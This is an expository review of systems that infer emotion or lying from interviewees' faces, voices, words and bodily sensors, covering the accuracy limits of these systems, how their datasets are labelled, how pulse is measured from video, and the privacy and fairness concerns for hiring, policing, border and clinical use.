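# Reading emotion and deception from face, voice and words in interviews, and the privacy of the sensors used

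## What these systems do with a recorded interview

Multimodal emotion-aware systems record a person's face, voice and words, and use the recording to estimate what the person feels or whether the person is lying. Each source of evidence is a channel, which papers in the field call a "modality": visual (face, gaze and posture), vocal (the manner of speaking) or verbal (the words themselves). Most current systems for interviews need only a camera and a microphone, while older ones relied on worn sensors, such as wristbands or finger electrodes, that record pulse, sweating and similar signals. Developers intend these systems mainly for hiring, police questioning, border control and clinical assessment. Proponents often claim that several channels together give a better judgement than the best channel alone, and that a camera intrudes less than a sensor strapped to the body. Neither claim is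 obviously true, and both depend on how a system turns a recording into a number.

### One job interview, from camera to score

Wang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *E-AVI*, describe a system they tested partly on interviews with 101 frontline employees of three hotels in southern China. Each employee answered five questions, with 60 seconds to prepare and 60 seconds to speak. Raters from human resources marked every answer from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, and the system had to predict those marks.

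The camera and microphone supply video and sound, and a transcript supplies the words. Ordinary signal processing measures prosody (the pitch, loudness, pace and pauses of the speech). A multimodal language model, which takes video and sound as well as text, then produces a list of short observations. Each observation gives its channel, a type of event, a start and end time, and a description in plain language. For example, one might record a three-second pause near the start of an answer. The model also produces a numerical summary of each channel, which people can't read but which holds information the observations leave out. A small scoring network weighs the observations and summaries together and outputs the score. Researchers call this combining of channels fusion. The process takes about 15 seconds per answer on one graphics processor.

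In this design, a second language model turns the observations into written feedback and answers a recruiter's follow-up questions. If the existing observations do not contain the answer, the system searches the recording again and may add new ones, but it does not change the score. A recruiter who learns this way that the first pass missed something has to correct for it without the system's help.

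On the hotel interviews, the predicted marks differed from the human marks by half a point on average. The rank correlation between the two was 0.64, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The test group had only about ten people, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.43 to 0.71. Even perfect predictions would only reproduce the raters' opinions. Two annotators checked 870 of the observations against the recordings and found 80.8% fully supported. The verbal observations were more reliable than those about voice or picture.

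Wang and colleagues also removed one channel at a time, using *RecruitView* (2025), a public collection of interview answers scored from pairwise human judgements. The rank correlation fell from 0.54 to 0.44 without the words, to 0.46 without the sound and to 0.49 without the video, so the video contributed least.

Other developers arrange the same steps differently. *PolyInterview* (2026), a system for practice interviews, has separate evaluators for non-verbal behaviour, speech delivery and content. Li and Hu (2025), in *Listening to the Unspoken*, compress all three channels into one shared representation, score each of a candidate's six answers and average the results into five final scores.

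These hiring systems predict performance or personality. Systems that read emotion or deception are built in much the same way but produce different outputs. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that return either an emotion label or a written explanation. Deception detectors usually produce a deception score, which estimates how likely a statement is to be false. According to *DecepGPT* (2026), most of them reduce this score to a verdict of truthful or deceptive and give a reviewer little to inspect.

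### A movement, a reading, a feeling and an intention

Suppose a recruiter asks a candidate why she left her last job, and the candidate draws her brows together. Specialists code this muscle movement as an action unit. An observer may read it as annoyance, but she could just as well be concentrating. Whether she is annoyed or calm, she could be telling the truth or trying to mislead the recruiter.

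People who describe or sell interview systems often treat four different tasks as one. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists separate tasks for observable expressions, the emotions that viewers attribute to people they see, the state a person experiences, and social meanings such as intent. Success at one task is no evidence of success at another, because each needs its own ground truth, the independent fact against which developers train and test a system. Datasets differ in which of these facts their labels record. *AVI-Personality* (2026), a collection of 3,876 interview videos from 646 people, makes a similar separation in personality research. It keeps participants' reports of their own personality apart from observers' ratings, and both apart from recruiters' ratings of competence.

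Inferring intention from feeling is the weakest step. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, points out that fear of being judged deceptive changes the body's responses, but that honest people feel this fear too. It also cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react much as liars are expected to.

Behaviour on video has the same ambiguity. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) compared speakers who had a reason to want to be believed with speakers who had none. Judges who saw only the picture judged the unmotivated speakers truthful 54% of the time and the motivated ones 47%. Motivation made no difference to how truthful the speakers sounded. Almost everyone in a real interview badly wants to be believed, so any system that learns from observers' visual impressions is likely to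 pick up this bias against honest people.

### The polygraph and affective computing

People were inferring lies from bodily arousal before computers existed. Vittorio Benussi published on breathing and lies in 1914, and a year later William Moulton Marston, a graduate student at Harvard, began using blood pressure to test for deception. When Marston offered the method to the US government in 1917 as a way to catch spies, the reviewer John F. Shepard objected that many other circumstances would produce the same reactions. In 1921 John Larson built a prototype that recorded several signals at once. Two years later, in the *Frye* case, a US appeals court upheld the exclusion of Marston's testimony because the test lacked general scientific acceptance. Testing continued despite the ruling. The National Research Council recounts that Leonarde Keeler patented a machine and from 1946 tested all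 690 employees of a contractor at the Oak Ridge nuclear site, in a programme that ended in 1953 amid accusations of coercion.

In a modern polygraph examination, the examinee answers yes-or-no questions while sensors record breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) cites a consensus that polygraph accuracy is close to chance under rigorous conditions. The National Research Council, however, analyzed 57 studies and found that tests about a specific incident were well above chance in accuracy, though well below perfect. It found no justification for extending that result to staff screening.

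Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defined affective computing in 1995 as "computing that relates to, arises from, and deliberately influences emotion". Picard (2010), in *Affective Computing*, recalls that the original plan was to build wearable technology that would measure emotion in daily life, and that colleagues thought it absurd. An early experiment, reported by Healey and Picard (1998) in *Digital Processing of Affective Signals*, used four bodily signals to recognise only states that a person was expressing on purpose. To illustrate the technology's value, Picard describes a young autistic woman who wore a wristband that measured skin conductance. She showed the data to a friend who had told her to stop pacing, and he saw that pacing had calmed her. She collected the measurements herself and chose who saw them, which people being interviewed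 can seldom do.

Both lines of work therefore started with sensors on the body, then moved to cameras and microphones for practical reasons. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *MuDD* that a polygraph needs special equipment and a controlled procedure. It also needs a trained operator and the subject's cooperation, which *The Truth and Nothing but the Truth* (2019) describes as a drawback. Video works at a distance and on a large scale, both advantages cited in *Introducing Representations of Facial Affect in Automated Multimodal Deception Detection* (2020), and it is cheap enough for an online service. Software improved over the same years, moving from hand-designed measurements to deep learning and then to large language models.

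*Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023) notes that the available recordings lack the control questions that give a polygraph examiner a baseline, and that no expert conducts the questioning. Jiang and colleagues put typical published results for contactless detection, which attaches nothing to the body, at 63% to 73%. They attribute the difficulty partly to facial signs of lying, which vary more from person to person than skin conductance does. The literature often calls contactless methods "non-invasive" because they use no electrodes, regardless of how much a recording reveals. These methods can also be used without the subject's cooperation or knowledge.

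### The human benchmark

People are poor at detecting lies unaided, so machines have a low standard to beat. Bond and DePaulo pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 judges tried to tell strangers' lies from truths in real time, without training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because people tend to believe what they are told. Accuracy therefore depends on the share of statements that are lies, and Bond and DePaulo estimate it at roughly 60% when almost nobody lies and 48% when almost everybody does.

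Police officers, judges and job interviewers did no better than students when both groups judged the same material. Accuracy depended more on what people could see or hear than on their profession. People were right 50.5% of the time with the picture alone, 53.0% with the sound alone and 54.0% with both. The picture added almost nothing to the voice and words, and in experiments that compared sound alone with sound and picture directly, the difference was not statistically significant.

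*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) gives two possible explanations for why people are poor at detecting lies. They may rely on the wrong cues, in which case a machine could do better by finding the right ones. Or behaviour may contain few valid cues, which would leave little for better software to find. An earlier review of 158 cues judged most of them unreliable, which supports the second explanation, but a machine might still detect weak cues that people miss.

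### Reading a system's accuracy

A single percentage can mislead even when it is correct. The following table gives invented results for 100 statements, 20 of them lies.

| | System's verdict: lie | System's verdict: truth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual lies | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Actual truths | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, here 12 plus 68 out of 100, or 80%. Although this is well above the human 54%, a rule that labels every statement true would also score 80% without examining anything. The score of such a rule is called chance level, and for accuracy it is 50% only when half the statements are lies. Box of Lies, a set of 1,049 utterances from a television game, contains 862 lies, so always answering "lie" scores 82%. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, each participant lied in 2 of 20 answers, so always answering "truth"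 would score 90%.

F1 shows what accuracy can hide. It combines precision, the share of flagged statements that are lies (12 of 24, or 50%), with recall, the share of lies that the system flags (12 of 20, or 60%):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.55

The rule that labels everything true catches no lies and gets an F1 of 0. F1 has a weakness too, because it depends on which class is the target. When truths are the target instead of lies, the same table gives an F1 of 0.87. The choice of measure can also change a ranking. *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2025 competition whose organisers ranked entries by accuracy. The winner had an accuracy of 62.4% and an F1 of 43.9%, while the runner-up had an accuracy of 60.4% and an F1 of 57.0%.

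Both measures depend on a threshold, the score at which the system's verdict changes from truth to lie, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie receives a higher score than a randomly chosen truth, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, whatever the share of lies. It cannot be calculated from the table, which records results at only one threshold. A high AUC also does not determine which errors will occur. The National Research Council worked through an example in which an imaginary test with an index of this kind at 0.90 is given to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. At one threshold, the test flags 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees. At a stricter threshold, it flags 2 spies and 39 loyal employees.

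### Hiring, police, border and clinical interviews

Which of those thresholds is better depends on the consequences of each kind of error. In hiring, a false alarm can deny an honest applicant a job, and a miss gives the employer a worse hire than expected. Errors in police questioning are more serious because they may turn an investigation towards an innocent person or away from a guilty one. But police questioning is better suited to testing, because a question about a specific event, such as whether a suspect saw the victim on Monday, usually has a definite answer that other evidence may confirm.

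Border control screens many travellers with broad questions, and presumably few of them are lying. *The politics of deceptive borders*, a critique of the European project iBorderCtrl, warns that under such conditions even a lie detector that worked as its vendors promise would flag many honest people. Travellers can also hardly decline the interview.

Clinical interviews differ from all of these because the aim is usually to detect an illness. Researchers score the text, sound and video of such interviews for depression, and *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines the datasets they use. Patient and clinician normally both want a correct assessment, and the main dangers are a missed illness and needless treatment. The recording may still be the most sensitive of the four, and the law has separate categories for health data, biometric data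 and the inference of emotion.

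## Deciding what to infer and how the truth will be known

The developer of an interview system has to decide what its output will mean before recording anyone. The training labels determine this, because the system learns to reproduce them. A label can record an emotion that someone acted, that viewers thought they saw, or that the speaker reported, or it can record that a statement was false. Each kind of label supports a different claim, even with the same camera and software.

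### What each kind of label supports

Acted emotion is the easiest to collect, because a researcher can ask volunteers to look angry and label the pictures as anger. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, report that two-thirds of the face-perception studies in psychology and neuroscience from 2000 to 2020 used pictures from four sources, most of them posed. Some of the photographers asked for particular muscle movements, such as a wrinkled nose and parted lips for disgust, without mentioning an emotion. A system trained on these pictures can only be said to recognise the faces people make on request, since nobody in the pictures had to feel the emotion.

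Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* describes an analysis in which skilled actors portrayed the same emotion with a variety of facial expressions. Developers also can't assume that viewers judge posed and natural expressions alike. *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions* (2025) tested that assumption and, as its title indicates, rejected it.

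To label perceived emotion, raters watch a recording and choose the emotion they think the person feels. If they agree, the label records a shared impression, which may still be wrong. Dawel and colleagues compare this to trustworthiness, which people judge poorly from faces even though their impressions influence votes and criminal sentences. A system trained on raters' labels can help a candidate practising for an interview see how she is likely to come across, but an employer who treats the same output as what she feels is relying on the raters' guess.

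Self-reports come closest to what a person feels, but no instrument can check them. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on faces and feelings and found no bodily or brain measure that reliably tells one emotion from another. In anger, for example, skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. Self-reports are also imperfect because people can be in an emotional state without noticing it or finding words for it. Some researchers don't ask people what they feel and instead assume, for example, that a picture of a spider causes fear, which is not true of everyone. A system trained on self-reports can show, at best, that people who looked and sounded a certain way tended to say they were angry.

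Labeling a statement as deceptive requires knowing that it was false and that the speaker knew it was false. It doesn't require knowing what the speaker felt. A candidate who misremembers the year she changed jobs makes a false statement without lying. Developers who train a system on deception labels can claim that it detects lies like those in the training recordings, told by similar people for similar reasons. They need further tests to find out whether it can detect other lies.

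### Whether a face reveals a feeling

Systems that infer emotion from the face are usually built on the assumption that each emotion has its own facial configuration, which Barrett and colleagues call the common view. For this to work with anger, for example, people must scowl most of the time when they are angry (reliability) and seldom when they are not (specificity).

Barrett and colleagues examined six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The largest synthesis they cite pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The predicted facial expression appeared in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.31. In an earlier, smaller version of the synthesis, fear was the only emotion whose predicted expression appeared no more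 often than chance.

Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies don't report how often people make the expression without feeling the emotion. Suppose a candidate is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 22 of those 100. If she also scowls in 5% of the other 900 moments, because she is concentrating or confused, that adds 45 scowls. Only about a third of her scowls would then have happened when she was angry.

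Smiles raise the same problem. A Duchenne smile, which lifts the cheeks as well as the corners of the lips, supposedly shows genuine happiness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 produced one. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the winner's reported happiness did. But when researchers asked people in several countries to pose an emotion, they produced the expected expressions much more consistently, above all for anger, fear and surprise. People apparently share beliefs about how emotions look, and a system trained on posed faces learns to recognize expressions that match those beliefs.

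Defenders of basic emotion theory, which underlies the common view, propose that each emotion has a typical facial expression that varies around a core. People can suppress or exaggerate it according to social rules. This explains why some angry people don't scowl, but it doesn't help a system that relies only on the face.

The statistics are also disputed. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, ran three further meta-analyses of the same six emotions and concluded that the emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions. The average effect size for co-occurrence was 0.13 when they counted only full expressions and 0.23 when they also counted partial ones. The intensity of the reported emotion correlated with the intensity of the expression at 0.30.

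A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It notes that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of meta-analytic effects in social and personality psychology. It also objects that the main analyses of happiness left out studies of amusement and studies that followed the same person over several episodes. The objection about amusement has some merit, because an older review, *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (2013), found high agreement between amusement and smiling in several experiments.

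The two sides apply different standards. An effect can be large for social psychology but of little use for judging one person. A correlation of 0.30 means differences in reported feeling account for about 9% of the differences in expression. That is enough to reject the idea that faces are unrelated to feelings, but far too little to tell whether a particular candidate is angry.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) is the most ambitious defence of reading emotion from faces, and it drops the idea of six fixed expressions. The study collected 45,231 recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. Participants chose from 34 emotion words and rated the intensity of each feeling. The English and Japanese answers shared 21 dimensions of experience, and faces predicted at least 12 of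 them. The average facial expression of everyone who watched a video predicted the average feeling it aroused, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan.

With a single recording, the correlation fell to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. These figures compare one person's face with other people's reports, so they don't measure how well a face reveals its owner's feelings. The researchers also told participants to use their faces expressively, after people in pilot tests said they had held back. A nervous candidate is likely to hold back too. The lead authors work at Hume AI, which develops emotion-reading software, but their own results clearly show the drop from group to individual. They also found that Japanese participants expressed many emotions less intensely, so a system calibrated on Americans could easily miss feelings in a Japanese interviewee.

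The newest overview, *How and Why Emotions are Expressed* (Nikolic, Kret and colleagues, 2026), concludes that expressions do not directly reveal a person's internal state, because people regulate them to varying degrees. One of the reviews it draws on, *From seeing to showing*, found that the same stimulus produces very different facial expressions in different people, and in the same person at different times. It also notes that few neuroscience studies have examined facial expressions during actual emotional experiences.

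*Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* examined two-person video calls, which are closer to a remote interview. Speakers reported the most anger, sadness or joy in the condition designed to arouse that feeling, but measured facial anger and sadness did not differ between conditions. Facial joy was about as high when speakers were angry as when they were joyful. Their faces may not have shown these feelings, or the measurement may have missed them, but in either case such a tool would mislead a recruiter.

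### From a feeling to a lie

Many deception detectors still depend on emotion, even if only as one input among several. The usual argument is that lying causes fear of discovery, guilt or extra mental effort, and that these states change how the liar behaves in ways a camera or microphone can pick up. For the method to work, these changes must also be rarer in people telling the truth.

Whether a lie causes fear depends on what the liar stands to lose. Guilt depends on whether the liar thinks the lie is wrong, and someone following an experimenter's instructions or the rules of a game has little reason to think so. Mental effort is a more promising sign of lying, because an invented story has to stay consistent. But a liar who has told the story many times may find it easy, while an honest person may struggle to recall a meeting from three years ago.

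The second step relies on links between feeling and behaviour that the research on faces found to be weak. Fear matters most to the argument, but it was the only emotion whose predicted face did no better than chance in the earlier synthesis. There is even less research on guilt. Barrett and colleagues cite another team's search of a psychology database for work on facial expression, which found more than 700 entries for the six standard emotions and fewer than 70 for a group that included guilt, shame and contempt. Effort can be mistaken for anger, because a scowl of concentration can look just like an angry one.

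The behaviour must then be visible, but people often control their observable actions to avoid exposure, according to *SVC 2026*, the report of a deception detection competition (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026). Some faces also reveal little even without deliberate control. Jiang and colleagues show one participant whose face changes clearly during a lie and another whose face barely moves.

In a simple chain from lying to fear to a facial expression, the correlations multiply, so lying is more weakly correlated with the expression than with fear. If lying and fear had a correlation of 0.5, which is only a guess, and fear and the expected expression had a correlation of 0.3, then lying and that expression would have a correlation of 0.15.

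Researchers can also skip the intermediate steps and compare the behaviour of liars and truth-tellers directly. Bella DePaulo and colleagues did this in *Cues to Deception* (2003), a meta-analysis of 158 cues. In Lin and colleagues' summary, liars gave fewer details, corrected themselves less often, pressed their lips together more, and sounded less involved and more tense. These differences were larger when the liars were more motivated.

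Most of the differences between lies and truths were small, with a median of about 0.10 standard deviations. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, a cue with the median difference has an AUC of only about 0.53, barely better than guessing. The amount of detail differed more, by about 0.30 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of roughly 0.58. Eye contact, which many people trust as a cue, showed almost no difference. Combining many weak cues may work better than using any one alone, provided that the cues carry separate information and still work on new people.

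The last requirement, that honest people seldom behave in the same way, is the hardest to meet. For example, a candidate may have been dismissed from her last job after a complaint that later proved baseless. When the recruiter asks why she left, she answers truthfully but fears that he won't believe her, so her voice tightens and she pauses to choose her words. The next candidate invented a degree and has described it calmly in ten earlier interviews. A system that measures fear and effort would rate the first candidate as more likely to be lying.

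Comparing each person's answers with that person's own calm behaviour removes some differences between people, such as a naturally high voice. It does not protect an honest candidate from being mistaken for a liar, because her fear rises at the question the recruiter cares about. Higher stakes may make liars easier to detect, but they also give honest people more to fear.

### Where deception datasets get their labels

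A developer can train a system directly on lies and truths instead of inferring deception from emotion. The system's reliability then depends on the labels. The table compares six widely used datasets. Most of its figures come from Zhu and colleagues, and those for MDPE come from Jiang and colleagues.

| Dataset | People | Clips (lies / truths) | Setting | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
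| Real-life Trial | 56 | 121 (61 / 60) | Courtrooms, plus some television and exoneration footage | Trial outcomes and police findings |
| MU3D | 80 | 320 (160 / 160) | Laboratory | Set task: a true or false description of someone the participant likes or dislikes |
| Bag-of-Lies | 35 | 325 (162 / 163) | Laboratory | Participant's own choice to describe a picture truthfully or not |
| Box of Lies | 26 | 1,049 (862 / 187) | US television game | Truth-or-lie tag on each utterance |
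| DOLOS | 213 | 1,675 (899 / 776) | UK comedy game show | Whether the story told in the game was true |
| MDPE | 193 | 6,209 minutes in total | Simulated interview | Truth-or-lie label on answers in the simulation |

These collections are small for machine learning. The clips in Real-life Trial average 28 seconds, and the whole set lasts less than an hour. DOLOS has more people than any of the others, but its clips last only 2 to 19 seconds. *DecepBench* (Braverman, Maganti and colleagues, 2025) added transcripts to DOLOS, so developers can test systems on words as well as on the face and voice.

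Real-life Trial is attractive because its speakers had a lot to lose. Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues describe how the clips were labelled in *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data*. After a guilty verdict, the compilers took deceptive clips from the defendant and truthful ones from witnesses in the same trial. In some cases they took both from one suspect, labelling a denial of the crime as deceptive and answers the police had verified as truthful. They also labelled testimony in favour of a guilty suspect as deceptive, and statements by people the courts had exonerated as truthful.

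A verdict on whether someone committed a crime is a poor guide to whether a particular sentence is a lie. In one sample transcript labelled deceptive, the speaker denies any part in a woman's disappearance, but he also says, truthfully, that he was married and that the woman had disappeared. Because the label covers the whole passage, a system trained on it learns to treat the true sentences as examples of lying too.

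A witness who testifies for a guilty friend may sincerely believe the friend is innocent, yet the clip counts as deceptive. Verdicts can also be wrong. Şen and colleagues cite 873 exonerations recorded in the United States between 1989 and 2012. If the compilers had labelled an exonerated person's denials on the day of the conviction, they would have labelled honest statements as lies.

The labels may also let a system score well without detecting lies. When many of the lies come from defendants and many of the truths come from witnesses, the system can do this by recognising who is on trial. Defendants and witnesses may differ in their clothes, their place in the courtroom, the questions they face and how distressed they are. These differences would not help an employer or a police officer detect a lie.

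Şen and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain whether every clip is truthful. They therefore relabelled the material by person, using only the trial outcome, which gave 24 deceptive and 35 truthful people. This fits the source of the labels better, but the system now predicts whether a court convicted the speaker. Its accuracy measures how well it detects deception only if the court was right. With only 59 people, classifying one person differently changes the accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

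Laboratory studies have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. In Bag-of-Lies, researchers can check each description against the picture being described. Participants choose when to lie, which is more natural than lying on instruction. The labels in MU3D are slightly less certain, because only the participant knows whether he likes the person he is describing. Jiang and colleagues get very certain labels in their dataset, MuDD, by having participants deny a number they secretly picked.

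But little happens to people whose lies fail in these studies. Şen and colleagues warn that participants may feel neither aroused nor strongly motivated, which makes it hard to apply the results to real life. Fear and guilt, two of the three supposed causes of visible signs of lying, are then mostly missing. A poor laboratory result might therefore underestimate what a camera could detect in a police interview, while a good one might depend on habits peculiar to the task, such as how students describe pictures when they are making things up.

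Game shows add an audience and some pressure to win, but the rules invite everyone to lie and the players are there to entertain. Like verdicts, their labels may not fit every statement they cover. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a player falsely claims to have passed a toilet roll under a cubicle wall to Madonna. Under questioning, she adds that she had gone to a particular nightclub, which may well be true. A short clip labelled deceptive because the whole story is false may therefore contain no false statement.

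MDPE looks most like an interview and has about 32 minutes per person, far more than the others. It is still a simulation, so its participants were not risking a job or their freedom.

A developer who wants high stakes and dependable labels could record real interviews and later check individual claims, such as a degree or the dates of a previous job. The developer would still need to separate lies from mistakes, and to collect both true and false answers from the same people so that the system could not succeed by recognising individuals. A candidate's reasons for leaving a job, or her enthusiasm for the new one, would still have no reliable label because nobody can check them.

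## Choosing between worn sensors and cameras: what each can measure

After choosing the labels, a developer has to choose sensors. Worn sensors generally measure bodily signals better than cameras do, but they take time to fit and remind the interviewee that she is being measured. Online interviews already use a camera and a microphone, so developers have tried to get the same signals from those.

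### Sensors on the body

A skin conductance sensor passes a very small current between two electrodes, usually on the fingers or palm. Arousal makes the sweat glands there more active, and damp skin conducts better. The response takes several seconds, so when Jiang and colleagues recorded their MuDD dataset, they left ten seconds after every question to let the signal rise and recover. Pauses that long would be unusual in ordinary conversation.

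*Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection* (2026), a survey, lists systems that distinguish stress from no stress with roughly 84% to 98% accuracy. One of them scored 84.6% and 92.8% on two datasets it was not trained on. But it first scaled each person's readings by that person's unstressed average, and another study in the survey discarded the first 15 minutes of every recording. An interviewer would therefore probably need a calm period with each candidate before asking anything important. Even then, the system would only detect stress, which honest candidates also feel.

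A finger clip or wristband measures the pulse by shining light into the skin and detecting how much returns, which changes as each heartbeat pushes blood through. An electrocardiogram (ECG) detects the heart's electrical activity. *Robust Prediction of Cardiorespiratory Signals from a Multimodal Physiological System* tested several sensors on the upper arm, and the ECG-type sensor had an average error of 0.6 beats per minute (bpm). In *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones*, wrist monitors had an average error of 2.8 bpm at rest. Either is accurate enough to show that someone's heart is racing.

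Brain-wave sensors are the hardest to fit into an interview. They record voltages through electrodes on the scalp, and researchers look for the P300, a response that peaks roughly 300 milliseconds after a person notices something meaningful. *Financial Incentive Does Not Affect P300 in the Complex Trial Protocol (CTP)* explains the usual procedure for a suspected theft. The stolen item, such as a diamond necklace, makes up about 15% of the items presented, and other jewellery makes up 70%. The remaining 15% are targets that require a special response, mainly to keep the person attentive. Because the person has to attend to these items, an interviewer can't run the procedure while discussing a candidate's career.

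Brain waves can still add information to skin conductance measurements. In *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test*, Gamer and Berti (2012) had 20 people carry out a mock crime and tested them a week later. How deeply participants had processed a detail of the crime affected their skin conductance more than their P300, a brain wave response, so the two signals apparently reflect different mental processes.

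### Cameras and microphones

An ordinary colour camera records facial movement, gaze and posture, along with faint changes in skin colour that follow the pulse. *PhysDrive* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives for measuring the pulse without contact. A near-infrared camera with its own lamp is less affected by changing daylight, but its pulse signal is weaker. Radar detects the tiny movements of the chest and doesn't depend on light, but it costs more and picks up vibration.

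Thermal cameras record skin heat, which researchers use to estimate blood flow in the forehead and around the eyes. *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* cites a study of 10 people in which this blood flow rose more steeply in those who lied. Ten people are far too few to establish that a steeper rise is a sign of lying, and the equipment is too specialised for an online interview.

A microphone records words and prosody but cannot measure sweating. One placed on the table also records the interviewer, so someone has to work out who is speaking when.

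Speth, Vance and colleagues (2021), in *Deception Detection and Remote Physiological Monitoring*, used most of these devices together. An actor dressed like a security official interviewed 70 people, who were told to lie in 9 of their 24 answers and earned more if they fooled him. Colour, near-infrared and thermal cameras filmed them while a microphone recorded the conversation and a finger clip recorded the pulse. The colour camera took 90 high-definition pictures a second, but the thermal camera took only 9 a second, at 80 by 60 pixels.

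| Sensor | What it records | Set-up | Effect on the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance electrodes | Sweating | Electrodes on the hand, plus a calm baseline | Long pauses between questions |
| Finger clip or wristband | Pulse | Seconds to put on | Slight |
| Brain-wave headset | Electrical response to an item | Electrodes on the scalp | Replaces conversation with a prepared list |
| Colour camera | Movement, gaze, pulse-related colour | Steady light and a visible face | Slight |
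| Thermal camera | Heat from the skin | Costly special equipment | Slight |
| Microphone | Words and prosody | A quiet room | Slight |

### From skin colour to a pulse rate

Each heartbeat sends blood into the small vessels of the face. Blood absorbs light, especially green light, so the skin briefly reflects slightly less. The change is too small to see, but remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) can detect it in ordinary video.

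The software first finds the face and selects pixels of skin, preferably on the forehead and cheeks. It then averages their red, green and blue values in each frame, which reduces the noise from single pixels. One minute of video at 30 frames per second becomes three series of 1,800 numbers each.

The pulse is only a small part of each series, because lighting and movement change the colours too. The simplest method uses the green series alone. A better one, called CHROM, relies on a distinction explained in *SigK* (2026): some light bounces straight off the surface of the skin, while the rest enters the skin and comes back out. Only the second part carries the pulse. Surface glare adds about equally to every colour, so subtracting one colour from another removes much of it. CHROM divides each colour by its average and forms two differences:

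X = 0.77R − 0.51G

Y = 0.77R + 0.51G − 0.77B

The pulse signal is then X − (σX ÷ σY) × Y, where σ is the standard deviation of each series. This subtraction cancels most of the brightness change caused by movement, which affects X and Y in much the same way, but keeps the pulse, which affects them differently. A related method, POS, uses the same model of reflected light but combines the colours differently.

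Next, a filter keeps only frequencies that a human heart could produce, for example 0.7 to 3 beats per second. A Fourier transform measures the strength of each remaining frequency, and the software takes the strongest as the heartbeat. If that is 1.2 beats per second, the heart rate is 72 beats per minute (bpm). *SeetaPsych v1.0* (2026), a toolkit for psychological measurement, searches only from about 50 to 120 bpm, so it would misread a frightened interviewee whose heart beats at 130.

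Many newer systems replace the colour formulas with a neural network trained on video and matching finger-clip recordings. In *SAMA*, Mishra (2026) instead improved the formulas without training. His method combines CHROM and POS and assumes that heart rate changes gradually, so a reading can't jump from 70 to 120 beats per minute in a second. It also gives less weight to any frequency that appears in head movement or background brightness, since neither contains a pulse.

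Every heart-rate reading from video is an average over a stretch of footage, usually 10 to 30 seconds. A heart at 72 bpm beats only 12 times in ten seconds. A candidate can tell a lie in two seconds, so a reading that covers the lie also includes heartbeats from before or after it.

### Light, movement and skin tone

rPPG works very well on people who sit still in good light. *Facial video photoplethysmography for measuring average and quasi-instantaneous heart rate* tested mostly young, white people at rest. The error was at most 1 bpm in all of the 60-second readings and in 94.5% of the four-second ones.

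Conversation makes the task harder. In the mock interviews, Speth and colleagues' best method had an average error of 3.16 bpm over 30-second windows. The root mean square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, was 11.2 bpm, so most readings were close but a few were badly wrong.

Mishra applied his method unchanged to five collections. With ten-second windows, the average error was 0.8 bpm on an easy collection, 9.1 bpm on handheld phone clips of heart patients, and 11.0 bpm on phone videos of two people in varied light and motion. The method also gives each reading a confidence rating, and withholding the lowest-rated fifth of readings lowered the overall error from 4.1 to 2.3 bpm. An interview system should also withhold low-confidence readings, even though it may lose data just when a candidate becomes agitated and moves.

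The physiological track of the SVC 2026 competition, reported by Zhu and colleagues, shows how much accuracy depends on training with videos similar to those in the test. The three teams that finished trained their systems on three fairly easy video collections and half of a harder one, MMPD. *Robust and Generalizable Heart Rate Estimation via Deep Learning for Remote Photoplethysmography* (2025) describes MMPD as one-minute videos of 33 people with medium to dark skin, who sit still, turn their heads, talk or walk under four kinds of light. On the other half of MMPD, the best entry had an average error of 3.20 bpm, and its readings correlated with the true heart rates at 0.86.

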